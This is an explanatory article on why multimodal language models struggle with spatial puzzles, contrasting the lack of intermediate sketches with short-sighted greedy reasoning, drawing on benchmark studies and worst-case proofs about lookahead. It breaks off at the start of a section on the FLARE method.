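# Short-sighted reasoning and the lack of sketching in multimodal language models

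## What do short-sighted reasoning and the lack of sketching mean?

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text and usually answers in text only. These models have often done much worse than people on problems that people solve by drawing or by mentally moving shapes, such as mazes, paper folding and sliding-block puzzles. Researchers have offered two explanations. One is that the models do not sketch, meaning that they reason in words without making pictures along the way. The other is that their reasoning is short-sighted, or myopic, meaning that they choose each step by how good it looks now, without working out where it leads.

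A small problem illustrates sketching. A vertical line touches the right side of a circle and runs downward, and the task is to name the lowercase letter they form. Most people picture the circle, attach the line and see a q. With more pieces to place, they might use a pencil, but they would still build the figure before recognising it.

The puzzle comes from Menon, Zemel and Vondrick's *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, a method for having models draw by writing code. GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model of May 2024, answered "b" when it had no means of drawing. Its written reasoning correctly described a round bowl with a stem on the right going down, but then matched that description to a letter whose stem is on the left and goes up. When its word choice was partly random, its answers varied among b, d, p and q, which all have a bowl and a stem. The phrase "on the right, going down" identifies the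 correct one, but only for a solver who can turn the phrase back into a shape.

### How a model handles a picture

Software first cuts the image into a grid of small squares, or patches. An image encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns the patches into vectors (long lists of numbers). Developers train the encoder so that its vectors share a space with the vectors that represent words, which lets the language model process words and patches as one sequence. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) describes the common method, in which developers align an image encoder to a working language model and then train the two together on text mixed with images. Like any language model, the combined model then produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

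Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, a survey of the field, write the process like this:

$$x_t \sim P(\cdot \mid x_{<t},\, v,\, Q)$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is all the text so far, $Q$ is the question and $v$ is the set of image vectors. The encoder computes $v$ once, and the model can use it at every token, but it never changes. It therefore describes only the input picture. Once the reasoning has moved a block or folded the paper, no picture of the new arrangement exists, and only the model's own text describes where things are.

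That text is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. It helps because each step becomes part of the input $x_{<t}$ for everything written after it, so the model can work out a little at a time and build on earlier steps. Researchers first prompted models to write these steps by including worked examples, then found that an instruction to think step by step was often enough. Recent reasoning models write long chains of thought without either.

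Models can do surprisingly well on some puzzles about imagined pictures by reasoning in words, without sketching. McCarty and Morales wrote dozens of harder variants of the letter puzzle. A classic example asks the solver to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, attach a capital J at the bottom centre, and name the resulting object, which is an umbrella. On their sixty items, 100 people averaged 2.85 points out of 5. Two 2025 models scored higher using only text, GPT-5 with 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro with 3.65. When the researchers cut GPT-5's reasoning to its minimal setting, its average fell to 2.04, so the written steps accounted for a good part of its performance.

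A sketch here is any picture that a solver makes while reasoning to help solve the problem, such as an extra line in a geometry figure, a marked path through a maze, or a redrawn board. Su and colleagues express the difference in a second formula, in which each reasoning step may be either text or an image. Unified multimodal models, which both read and generate pictures, can produce such images themselves. Other models can write a program that draws them.

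### Two separate claims

*PuzzleWorld* (2025) is a benchmark of puzzlehunt problems, in which solvers usually have to work out from text and pictures what the task is. Its error analysis lists myopic reasoning, missing sketching ability and the limits of reasoning in language among the weaknesses of the models of the time. Because an error analysis sorts failures after the fact, it cannot show that sketching or looking further ahead would have made an attempt succeed. Short-sighted reasoning and the lack of sketching are also quite different weaknesses, though they are easy to confuse when listed together.

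The claim about sketching is that the model's intermediate reasoning steps contain no pictures, and that this hurts its performance on problems that a picture would make much easier.

Short-sightedness concerns the rule for choosing, whatever the medium. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, give it an exact form. Let $s$ be the state, the full arrangement of the problem at one moment. Let $a$ be an action open to the solver, $T(s,a)$ the state to which that action leads, and $\hat r$ a score for that single step. The short-sighted solver then chooses

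$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat r\big(s, a, T(s,a)\big)$$

which is to say, the action with the best immediate score. A planner tries instead to maximise the sum of the scores along the whole path. The two can disagree badly, and Wang and colleagues call an action a myopic trap when it scores best now and leads somewhere poor. The remedy is lookahead: simulate the steps that would follow each option, compare the totals, then choose. How far the simulation has to reach is the planning horizon, the number of future steps that a solver must take into account to choose the present step well.

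This definition doesn't mention images, and Wang and colleagues ran their diagnostic experiments without them, on questions that a model answers by following links between facts. The definition also allows a text-only model to look ahead, since a chain of thought can try one option, follow it for four steps, and then go back and try another. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning nonetheless behaves like the short-sighted rule, a claim about what models do in practice that has to be tested with evidence.

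### One puzzle, two ways to fail

The 8-puzzle is a sliding-block puzzle on a three-by-three grid, with eight numbered tiles and one gap. A tile next to the gap can slide into it. The goal is to have the tiles read 1 to 8 in order with the gap at the bottom right. Consider this board:

```
3 1 2
4 5 6
7 8 _
```

Only the top row is wrong. A natural way to score a board is to add up how many squares each tile is from its correct square, ignoring the other tiles. The total here is 4, with the 3 two squares away and the 1 and the 2 one square away each. The only legal moves are to slide the 6 down or the 8 to the right. Both tiles are already in the correct place, so either move raises the total to 5. The next move then either undoes the first, which returns the total to 4, or raises it to 6. A solver who always picks the move with the lowest total will therefore slide the same tile back and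 forth forever. The puzzle can be solved, but every solution begins with a move that raises the total.

Drawing does not help this solver, because its problem is short-sightedness and not a loss of information. Even if it redrew the board perfectly after each move, it would still repeat the same cycle of moves.

The opposite case turns up in a sample run from Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, who gave 8-puzzles to four models as rows of digits and asked for a complete list of moves. The board was:

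```
6 2 1
_ 7 3
5 4 8
```

The model returned eighteen moves. The first seven are legal, but the eighth slides tile 1, which is diagonal to the gap at that point and cannot move. If tile 6 slides first, the eighth move and the ten after it solve the puzzle as written. The model had planned far enough ahead, but it either lost track of the board by one move or dropped a move while copying out the answer. A person with the board on the table would have noticed either mistake immediately.

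The two faults can also make each other worse. To look three moves ahead, a solver needs to know the board after each move of every option it considers. If its record of the board is unreliable, it will score positions that cannot occur, and its choices may look short-sighted even when its rule for choosing moves is sound. A wrong answer alone is not enough to identify which fault produced it.

Schepanowski and Ling tried to separate short-sighted reasoning from the lack of sketching by tracking the board for the model. At each turn they gave it the correct current board, a list of the legal moves and its own previous move, and asked for one move. None of the four models solved any of the fifty puzzles, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial. These failures look like short-sightedness alone, but the format probably contributed, because asking for one move at a time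 with almost no history encourages short-sighted play. GPT-5-Thinking had solved 30% of these puzzles when it could write out a whole solution at once with the best of three prompts.

### Why drawing helps people

Larkin and Simon's classic analysis, *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), distinguishes two ways a description and a diagram can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if everything in one can be worked out from the other. They are computationally equivalent only if, in addition, whatever is quick to work out from one is also quick to work out from the other. A good diagram often holds the same information as a paragraph but takes much less work to use.

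Their main example is a physics exercise with three pulleys, two weights and some ropes, where the solver has to find the ratio of the weights when the system is in balance. The answer is 5 to 1, and reaching it takes seven short inferences. If the problem is written as a list of statements, a solver who scans the list in order has to check 138 items, because each inference needs facts from different parts of the list. Some inferences also require reading the whole list to confirm that nothing else is holding the weight up. In the diagram, the ropes that matter to a pulley are the ones touching it, so the next fact is nearly always close by and the solver has to do almost no searching.

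Larkin and Simon describe two other ways a diagram saves effort. The solver can identify parts by location instead of by label, so they need not keep track of which rope was "Rope Rq". Drawing also produces some inferences automatically, as when drawing a line across two parallel lines creates eight angles that were not in the problem statement.

The figure of 138 comes from simulating a simple search procedure by hand, not from timing people. It applies only loosely to language models, because they do not scan their text line by line; attention lets each new token draw on all the earlier ones at once. The point that some conclusions can be read directly off a drawing seems more likely to apply, as the letter puzzle suggests.

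Drawings also work as memory. Tversky (2011) points out in *Visualizing Thought* that marks on a page persist, unlike speech and gesture. People can inspect them again, compare parts, regroup them and notice something new without holding everything in limited short-term memory. Paper is the most convenient surface for this, but people also lay out their ideas with sticks, stones and coffee cups, as Tversky describes in *The Cognitive Design of Tools of Thought* (2014). A physical 8-puzzle does the same two jobs as a drawing, since it records the position and puts the movable tiles right beside the gap.

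But Larkin and Simon add that a diagram is useful only to someone who has the right procedures for reading it. They mention physics professors who complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and suggest that students who cannot reach physical conclusions from a diagram will find it largely useless.

### Four points of failure

A model can fail at a visual problem by misreading the picture, losing track of the state, looking ahead poorly, or making poor use of a drawing once it exists. The 8-puzzle runs show the second and third failures. An illegal move is the usual sign that the model has lost track of the state, and a loop is the usual sign of poor lookahead. The runs don't test picture reading because the models received the boards as digits.

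How well a model reads the picture matters a great deal. *MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer et al., 2026) tested models on five kinds of visual puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty, and the easiest level needs only one step. Even at that level, the models other than Gemini 3, including GPT-5.1, could not reliably beat chance on four of the five tasks. A one-step problem requires no looking ahead, so a short planning horizon cannot explain the result. One way to check for a reading failure is to replace the picture with a transcription, a text description that keeps everything needed to solve the problem, and see whether the score rises.

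A correct drawing helps only if the model can read it, which discussions of sketching easily overlook. *Can Visual Scratchpads With Diagrammatic Abstractions Augment LLM Reasoning?* (Hsu, Poesia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. GPT-3.5 turned questions about networks ("is there an arrow from George to Knife?") into drawing commands, software drew the diagram, and a separate vision model read off the answer. On a test of fifty such questions, the system got 78% right, compared with 98% when a person read the diagrams. The diagrams were nearly always correct, but the vision model misread names and arrows. Those models are outdated, but the same fault can occur in any system that makes its own drawings. Experimenters can check for it by giving the model an oracle image, which is a correct picture that replaces the model's own.

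## What does a spatial problem lose when it is reasoned through in words?

The transcription load of a problem is the number of facts a solver must write down to describe it, plus the number the solver must rewrite after each move. It is low for grid puzzles and can be very high for irregular shapes.

### Counting the facts

Here is a small maze, with S for the start, E for the exit and # for a wall:

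```
S . # . .
# . # . #
# . . . #
# # # . .
. . . # E
```

Given the size of the grid, twelve facts describe it completely: the positions of the ten walls, the start and the exit. Each move changes only the solver's current cell, and the solver can check whether it is legal by looking up one other cell. The way out (right, down, down, right, right, down, right, down) takes eight moves, which do not get harder along the way.

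Now take six broken pieces of tile lying at odd angles in a rectangular tray. Each piece has seven corners, and the question is whether there is room to turn one piece by 20 degrees. Each corner needs two coordinates, so the pieces take 84 numbers and the tray another 8. The turn changes all fourteen numbers of the piece that moves. A corner at (4, 1), for instance, turned about the point (0, 0), goes to

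$$(4\cos 20^\circ - \sin 20^\circ,\ 4\sin 20^\circ + \cos 20^\circ) \approx (3.42,\ 2.31)$$

and the solver must do the same sum for the other six corners. None of this answers the question yet. To find out whether the piece hits anything, the solver has to compare each of its 7 edges with the 35 edges of the other pieces and the 4 sides of the tray, which makes 273 pairs. Even that covers only the final position, and a corner could catch on a neighbour halfway round. A person looking at the tray would probably just see whether there was a gap.

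In a shorter notation, the solver records each outline once and then tracks only the position and angle of each piece, so a move changes at most three numbers. But the solver has to recompute the fourteen coordinates before checking for collisions. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the text and the picture may be informationally equivalent, though the text takes much more work to use.

*Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) gives an upper limit on how much any record of the state, verbal or visual, can reduce uncertainty about the next step. The reduction cannot exceed the information the record holds about the state, or the information the step requires. A few symbols hold everything the next step requires in the maze, but in the tray a phrase such as "just left of the blue piece" holds much less than a collision check requires.

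Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) wanted to pair some puzzles in *VRIQ*, their benchmark of 1,391 IQ-style puzzles, with text descriptions that left out nothing important and did not give away the rule. They managed this for 209 matrix, sequence and odd-one-out puzzles. They excluded figure rotation and 3D puzzles because a text version would have lost too much of the layout or revealed the transformation that the solver had to find.

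### What the words leave out

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks for these losses in models' written reasoning. Its 388 questions test basic visual skills, such as following a tangled line or finding a matching shape, and need little language. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%.

One question shows a hexagonal structure with a gap and asks which piece fits. Gemini 3 Pro Preview described the candidates as having a "shoulder", a narrow neck or a protrusion on the left, and chose the wrong one. A word like "shoulder" fits many different outlines. Another question asks which bin each of three pieces of rubbish reaches along winding, crossing lines. The model described the route of one line in words ("curves down", "runs along the bottom") and ended up swapping two of the bins. Chen and colleagues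 explain that the model turns a continuous curve into a list of instructions, and every crossing then offers several ways to continue. If the text does not specify which line is which, one wrong turn puts the solver on another line for the rest of the route.

The scores fit fairly well with the idea that spatial detail is lost when an image is put into words. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 66.7% on questions about how an object looks from another side, which simple geometric rules can partly answer, but only 20.5% on counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden. However, a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish that putting the image into words caused a mistake, because the model may never have perceived the contour precisely enough to describe it. Other results in *BabyVision* also suggest that words are not the only problem. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2% in the version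 that reasons at length and 19.5% in the version that does not. When Chen and colleagues asked image generators to draw their answers on the picture instead of writing them, none solved a single maze.

In *Why Multimodal Models Struggle with Spatial Reasoning* (2025), Leonard, Woodard and Murray showed GPT-4o a figure and a cube and asked whether the cube was on the figure's left or right, with the figure turned to one of eight angles. The model failed once the figure's viewpoint differed from the camera's by about 90 degrees or more. The researchers then gave it a procedure in words: find which way the figure faces, find the cube's side as the camera sees it, and swap left and right if the figure faces the camera. This greatly improved the answers at 180 degrees but did not help at angles between 90 and 180. They conclude that language lacks the necessary precision. However, swapping left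 and right is exact only for a half turn, and their procedure had no rule for a figure turned partway, so a longer procedure might have done better.

### How an early misreading persists

A model that reasons in text usually starts by describing the picture. *MIRL* (2026), a training method for these models, rests on an inequality about that description. With $D$ for the description, $a$ for the answer, and $v$ and $Q$ for the image and the question as before,

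$$I(a; v \mid Q) \le I(D; v \mid Q)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The inequality means that the answer can contain no more information about the picture than the description does. If the description puts a block in the wrong place, every later step uses that wrong position, even if the logic is sound.

*MIRL* bases this on an analogy with a theorem, but the theorem applies only if the image affects the answer solely through the description. A multimodal language model can still use the image vectors at every token, so it could go back and correct itself. Experiments are needed to show whether models do this.

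Several observations suggest that the models of 2024 and 2025 often lost track of what was in a picture as they reasoned in text. *VisionPulse* (2026) gives an example in which a model inferred the colour of a traffic light from the motion of a car it had described earlier, although the light was in the picture. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tested how well a model could judge claims about an image at successive stages of its reasoning. The score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, fell steadily towards 0.5, the level of guessing. After training that rewarded correct judgements along the way, the score stayed at about 0.9 throughout, so reasoning in text does not have to make a model lose track of the picture.

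### Does thinking step by step lower accuracy?

If the text pulls a model away from the picture, the model might do better answering immediately than reasoning at length. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested this on thirteen spatial benchmarks in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*. Their April preprint counts seventeen models, and the version published in July counts twenty-one because it includes four more of OpenAI's models in the total. The questions are multiple choice and mostly concern photographs of real scenes. They ask which object is nearer, what lies to the left of what, or how a scene looks from another position.

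Each model answered under two prompts, one that just asked it to solve the question and one that told it to write out its thinking first. The figures below are average accuracies over the thirteen benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Thinking first | Direct | Effect of thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.95 | 58.52 | −2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.68 | 62.68 | −3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 64.50 | 67.11 | −2.61 |
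| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 65.43 | 66.07 | −0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.23 | 42.81 | −0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61.91 | 66.39 | −4.48 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 37.18 | 38.33 | −1.15 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 62.26 | 65.35 | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 65.55 | 65.05 | +0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.79 | 67.40 | +0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 69.00 | 69.65 | −0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.86 | 69.78 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 60.63 | 61.86 | −1.23 |

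All eight open models in the table had lower average accuracy when they reasoned before answering. Kancheti and colleagues give the average loss as 3%, though these eight differences average about 2.3 points. Results varied more on individual benchmarks. On MindCube, which asks about a scene photographed from several viewpoints, InternVL3.5-38B fell from 47.1% to 31.4%. On 3DSRBench, which asks about positions in three dimensions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 1.7 points.

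The other eight models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that their developers had trained further to reason about images. Six of them did better when told to answer directly, by between 0.1 and 1.8 points. Vision-G1 did 0.4 points worse. GThinker lost 23 points, but mainly because the direct prompt made it print blank lines until it ran out of space. Even with their own reasoning prompts, only Vision-G1 beat the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering directly, by 0.6 points.

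For OpenAI's models, the effect is close to zero, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that shorter reasoning protects these models. In one comparison, GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 3,600. This explanation is hard to check because GPT-5 models also do hidden reasoning, which the direct prompt probably did not stop.

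In one part of the study, the researchers replaced every image with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76% of the time when it answered directly, but only 43% of the time when it wrote out its thinking first. LLaVA-1.6-7B dropped from 86% to 33% and InternVL3-8B from 68% to 51%. Some of the models trained to reason did far worse, with GThinker at 6% and Vision-R1 at 7%.

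One question asked where a cave was in relation to some trees. Given a blank grey image, ViGoRL, one of the reasoning models, wrote that the cave entrance was at the bottom with the trees higher up, and supplied coordinates. The text was plausible because caves usually are below trees, and each sentence made the next easier to generate. Part of the effect may be a habit of always choosing a substantive answer, which a model could easily learn from training on questions that all have one. But the same three models, without retraining, abstained much less often when they reasoned in writing.

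These benchmarks mostly ask for one judgement about a photograph, so the study does not cover long puzzles that require tracking many moves. McCarty and Morales found the opposite on their letter puzzles, where GPT-5 did much better with more reasoning. However, those puzzles are given in words, so there is no picture for the written reasoning to drift away from.

### Look light, think heavy

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step ones on a wider range of tasks, twelve kinds in all. Writing out the steps lowered scores on object counting by 4.8%, on locating things in an image by 4.6% and on questions needing outside knowledge by 3.3%. It raised them on mathematics by 6.1%, on comparing several images by 4.9% and on science by 2.9%. On logic puzzles and algorithmic problems, it tended to help larger models and hurt smaller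 ones. These results roughly fit the idea that visual information is lost when a problem is put into words, since a mathematics problem often needs only a few facts from its diagram and the rest is algebra.

To find where models had difficulty, Jin and colleagues broke mathematics and logic problems into intermediate steps and turned these into separate test questions, or probes. Visual probes require the picture, for example to decide whether two triangles are similar, while textual probes can be answered without it, for example by solving an equation already derived from the figure. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the probes and GPT-4.1 checked them. People then checked them by hand and found 93.0% of the mathematical probes and 88.5% of the logical ones correct. On average, models did about 20% worse on the visual probes. Accuracy on the visual probes was also more closely related to accuracy on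 the full problems than accuracy on the textual probes was.

The researchers then looked at whether models rechecked the image as they reasoned. They split each chain of thought into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark doubts about the image ("let me double-check the image") and doubts about the argument ("my earlier assumption might be wrong"). Doubts about the argument peaked in the middle of the chain, while doubts about the image declined from start to finish. When the researchers covered crucial parts of the images with mosaics, models expressed more doubt of both kinds but still usually answered.

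Jin and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The weight on image tokens shrank as the reasoning of Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking grew longer. Some decline is inevitable because the weights add up to one and the text keeps growing, so the decline alone doesn't show that the model needed the picture and ignored it. The mosaic result is better evidence of that. The study appeared in mid-2026, but many of its models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, date from 2025 or earlier.

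### When the picture added little

*Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpatialEval, an earlier benchmark that made the problem look starker. It presented each task as a picture, as text, and as both together. Its text mazes looked much like the one above. Another task showed a five-by-five grid of animals, and a map task listed where each shop lay in relation to others.

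With pictures alone, most of the open models did little better than guessing on the maps and mazes. On the animal grids, the text-only model Mistral-7B scored 62.1% from the written version, while LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, built on the same language model, scored 47.1% from the picture. LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 39.0% on the grids with both the text and the picture, and 59.1% with the text alone. Replacing the picture with random noise also helped several models. The researchers' explanation was that these systems translate the image into the language model's terms and reason only there, and that the automatic translation is worse than one written by a person.

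Grids should be the images best suited to written translation, so the comparison was likely to favour text. Newer models also get much more from pictures. In Kancheti and colleagues' grey-image test, without the extra option, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 62.7% to 38.6%, about the level of guessing, so the pictures had contributed a great deal. *VRIQ* includes stronger models from 2026. On its abstract figure-rotation puzzles, seventeen older or smaller models averaged 25.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.8% and people scored 93.3%. The models had no drawing tools, and figure rotation is one of the categories that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues judged too hard to put faithfully into text. A model can therefore score well on puzzles that are hard to transcribe, perhaps because it can use the image vectors without describing everything in them. Progress is uneven, however.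 GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 35.1% on rotation puzzles made from natural images, and the three 2026 models averaged 34.6% on abstract 3D puzzles, where people scored 85.0%.

### Is the fault in the reading or in the words?

Many researchers think that the errors blamed on reasoning in words mostly arise earlier, when the model reads the picture. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, using puzzles in the style of ARC, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples, usually pairs of coloured grids, and applies it to a new one. They point out that people find the same puzzle easy as a picture and hard as lists of digits, so a low score may reflect the format rather than the reasoning.

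Their experiment has two stages. A model first describes each image separately, so that no hint about the rule can pass between images, and then solves the puzzle using both the descriptions and the images. GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, a simplified ARC, and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, which asks what a set of line drawings has in common. On ACRE, a test about which objects make a board light up, the older LLaVA-1.5 went from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's descriptions thus closed most of the gap between LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o, which scored 93% on its own.

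The researchers also read through failed attempts and traced about 80% of them to misperception. Their counting rule inflates that share because it records only the earliest mistake in each failure. On Bongard-LOGO, adding descriptions cut perception errors from 32 to 13, but reasoning errors rose from 6 to 14. Some puzzles had both faults, and fixing the perception error exposed the reasoning error. The gains also came from putting the pictures into words, which works best when the pictures are easy to transcribe. A result on coloured grids therefore doesn't show that words would work as well for the tray of broken tiles.

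A third possibility is that the model takes in the picture correctly but the information does not reach the part that generates text. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) used linear probes, which are simple predictors trained on a model's internal vectors, to look for the positions of data points in charts. The image encoders represented the positions accurately, but the language models often failed to use them. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes a related failure, in which unified multimodal models can draw an image accurately from memory but cannot describe it correctly in words.

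*VRIQ* has the most recent evidence on the dispute. For each of the 209 puzzles with verified descriptions, each model described the puzzle and solved it in one response. Another model, GPT-5.2, then judged whether the description was correct. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report.

| Model | Correct descriptions | Right answers with a correct description | Right answers with a faulty description |
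|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 25 of 209 | 13 of 25 | 43 of 184 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 130 of 209 | 90 of 130 | 18 of 79 |
| GPT-4o | 193 of 209 | 175 of 193 | 2 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 of 209 | 163 of 179 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 177 of 209 | 156 of 177 | 28 of 32 |

For the three older models, a faulty description usually went with a wrong answer, as the inequality in *MIRL* suggests. For the two 2026 models, a faulty description made almost no difference to whether the answer was right. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn against reading much into a failed description, since the judge may reject one that was good enough, and a reasoning model may settle on its answer before it writes the description. Either way, the strongest models no longer seem to depend on the written description, at least in puzzles like these.

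The two 2026 models also got 9% to 12% of the puzzles wrong after describing them correctly, which looks like a failure of reasoning. Some of these cases may be mislabelled, because the judge disagreed with human annotators on 6% of Claude Opus 5's descriptions and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-4o provides firmer evidence of reasoning failures, because it still missed 10% to 17% of the puzzles, depending on the category, when the researchers gave it verified descriptions. With verified descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 38.3% to 66.7% on sequence puzzles. Reading the puzzles seems to have been a large part of the problem for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the weaker model, but a small part for GPT-4o.

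Text can describe all 209 puzzles faithfully, so they don't test what happens when it can't. A better test would vary how hard a puzzle is to put into words. Researchers could build the same sliding puzzle twice, once on a grid and once with irregular pieces at odd angles, give the model a verified starting position for each, and ask where everything is after each move. If the main problem is perception, the verified start should remove most of the difference in accuracy between the two versions. If the main problem is reasoning in words, accuracy should still fall faster with each move on the irregular version. Letting a program do the coordinate arithmetic would show how much of that fall came from miscalculation, and linear probes on the encoder would show whether it had represented the positions.

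## Why might step-by-step reasoning commit too early?

A model can know where every piece is and still choose the wrong next move. Wang and colleagues argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning tends to make this mistake on long problems because it commits early to whatever looks best at the time and rarely recovers.

### A maze with a tempting corridor

```
. . . . .
. # # # .
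S . . # E
```

The walker starts at S and has to reach the exit, E. An obvious way to judge a square is to count the squares across and down to the exit, ignoring walls. The start is 4 squares away. Corridor A runs right, through squares that are 3 and then 2 away, and stops at a wall. Corridor B runs up, through squares that are 5 and then 6 away, before it turns along the top row and comes down to the exit. The route through B takes eight moves.

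In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the walker's square is the state $s$, and each step is an action $a$ that leads to a new square $T(s,a)$. The score $\hat r$ of a step is here the reduction in distance: +1 for a step closer and −1 for a step away. The return of a path $\tau$ with $H$ steps is the total of its scores, where $\hat r_i$ is the score of step $i$:

$$R(\tau)=\hat r_1+\hat r_2+\dots+\hat r_H$$

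In this maze, the return is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. The route through B loses 2 and then gains 6, for a return of 4, while corridor A never yields more than 2.

The short-sighted, or greedy, rule sends the walker into A because +1 is greater than −1. At the wall, the walker can only move back one square, and the rule then sends it to the wall again, much as the greedy 8-puzzle solver slid one tile back and forth.

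A walker who looks two moves ahead still chooses A, because two moves along A return +2 and two moves along B return −2. A walker who looks three moves ahead finds that A has no third square and, if a dead end counts as failure, takes B. A walker who judged by distance alone and could step back and forth inside A would have to look seven moves ahead to prefer B.

### How bad can the greedy choice be?

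Wang and colleagues prove several worst-case results. In these proofs, the solver chooses steps by a score $\hat u(s,a)$, which represents how good a step appears, while the environment gives the rewards $\hat r$. The score $\hat u$ need not reflect what happens later.

Suppose that in some state the solver prefers action $a$ to action $b$, so that $\hat u(s,a) > \hat u(s,b)$. Then for any horizon $H \ge 2$ and any number $M > 0$, however large, there is an environment in which

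$$R(\tau(\pi_{\text{greedy}})) = 0, \qquad \max_{\pi} R(\tau(\pi)) \ge M$$

An example with two moves is enough for the proof. The first move is either $a$ or $b$, and neither gives an immediate reward. The move after $a$ also gives no reward, while the move after $b$ gives a reward of $M$. The solver chooses $a$, cannot go back, and ends with no reward.

One natural remedy is beam search, which keeps the best $B$ partial paths instead of one, ranked by the sum of their scores so far. A beam of two would solve the little maze, provided it never retraced a step, because the maze has only two corridors. If there were a second corridor like A, those two would fill the beam and corridor B would drop out. The general proof works the same way. For any width $B$, the environment has $B+1$ decoy actions that score 1 and one good action that scores 0. Beam search discards the good path at the first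 move, before any reward has appeared, and its return is again zero.

One step of lookahead solves the two-move environment. The solver adds up what it would receive after each option, finds 0 for $a$ and $M$ for $b$, and takes $b$. So in some environments, every rule that chooses by immediate scores gets nothing, while one step of lookahead gets the best possible return.

Lookahead fails in turn when the payoff lies beyond its reach, as it does for the walker who searches two moves ahead. For a solver that adds up the next $k$ rewards, with $R_{\max}$ as the largest possible single reward, Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between its return and the best one can be at least

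$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

Their example is a series of forks. At each fork, the two branches look the same for $k$ moves, and the good branch gives a reward on the next move. A solver that looks $k=3$ moves ahead would miss five of these rewards in a 21-move task.

All these proofs fix the solver's preferences first and then build an environment where they fail. They show that any score that ignores the future fails in some environment, but not how well a score does if it already takes the future into account. In the maze, the true walking distance to the exit is 8 squares from the start, 9 from the first square of A and 7 from the first square of B, so a greedy walker who judged squares by that distance would go straight out through B. Whether step-by-step reasoning commits too early therefore depends on how much a model's preference for the next step already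 reflects later ones, which has to be tested by experiment. The lookahead solver in the proofs also knows exactly where every move leads, which a real model may not.

### Traps in a network of facts

In their diagnostic experiments, Wang and colleagues used questions that can be answered from a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link joins two things, such as a film and its director. The model starts at the thing named in the question and follows links until it reaches the answer. The questions came from WebQSP, where most answers are one or two links away, and ComplexWebQuestions, where they are typically two to four links away. Each question came with a section of the graph that always contained a route to the answer. The default model was LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024.

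The researchers changed only the rule for choosing a link, keeping the model, the surrounding software and the scoring the same. They compared the greedy rule, a beam search of width eight, and a lookahead that followed each option for two steps before comparing totals. As the required number of links rose, accuracy dropped quickly for the greedy rule and the beam search, and more slowly for the lookahead.

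They also looked for traps, meaning first steps that ranked among the best by immediate score but put the answer out of reach or much further away, when a sound alternative existed. The figures below are averages over the two question sets and a third, GrailQA. The last column is the researchers' own method, FLARE.

| Measure | Greedy | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
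| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Still reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search fell into traps even more often than the greedy rule, which fits the proof that a wider search does not solve the problem when it ranks paths by the same local scores.

In another test, the researchers chose the first step themselves. The rules performed about equally well when that step was correct, and all of them failed when it was a trap. They conclude that early commitment is the main cause of failure on long questions. However, this result follows partly from the set-up. Some traps make the answer unreachable by definition, and on a question with only two or three links, the first link is a large part of the task.

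### How FLARE looks ahead

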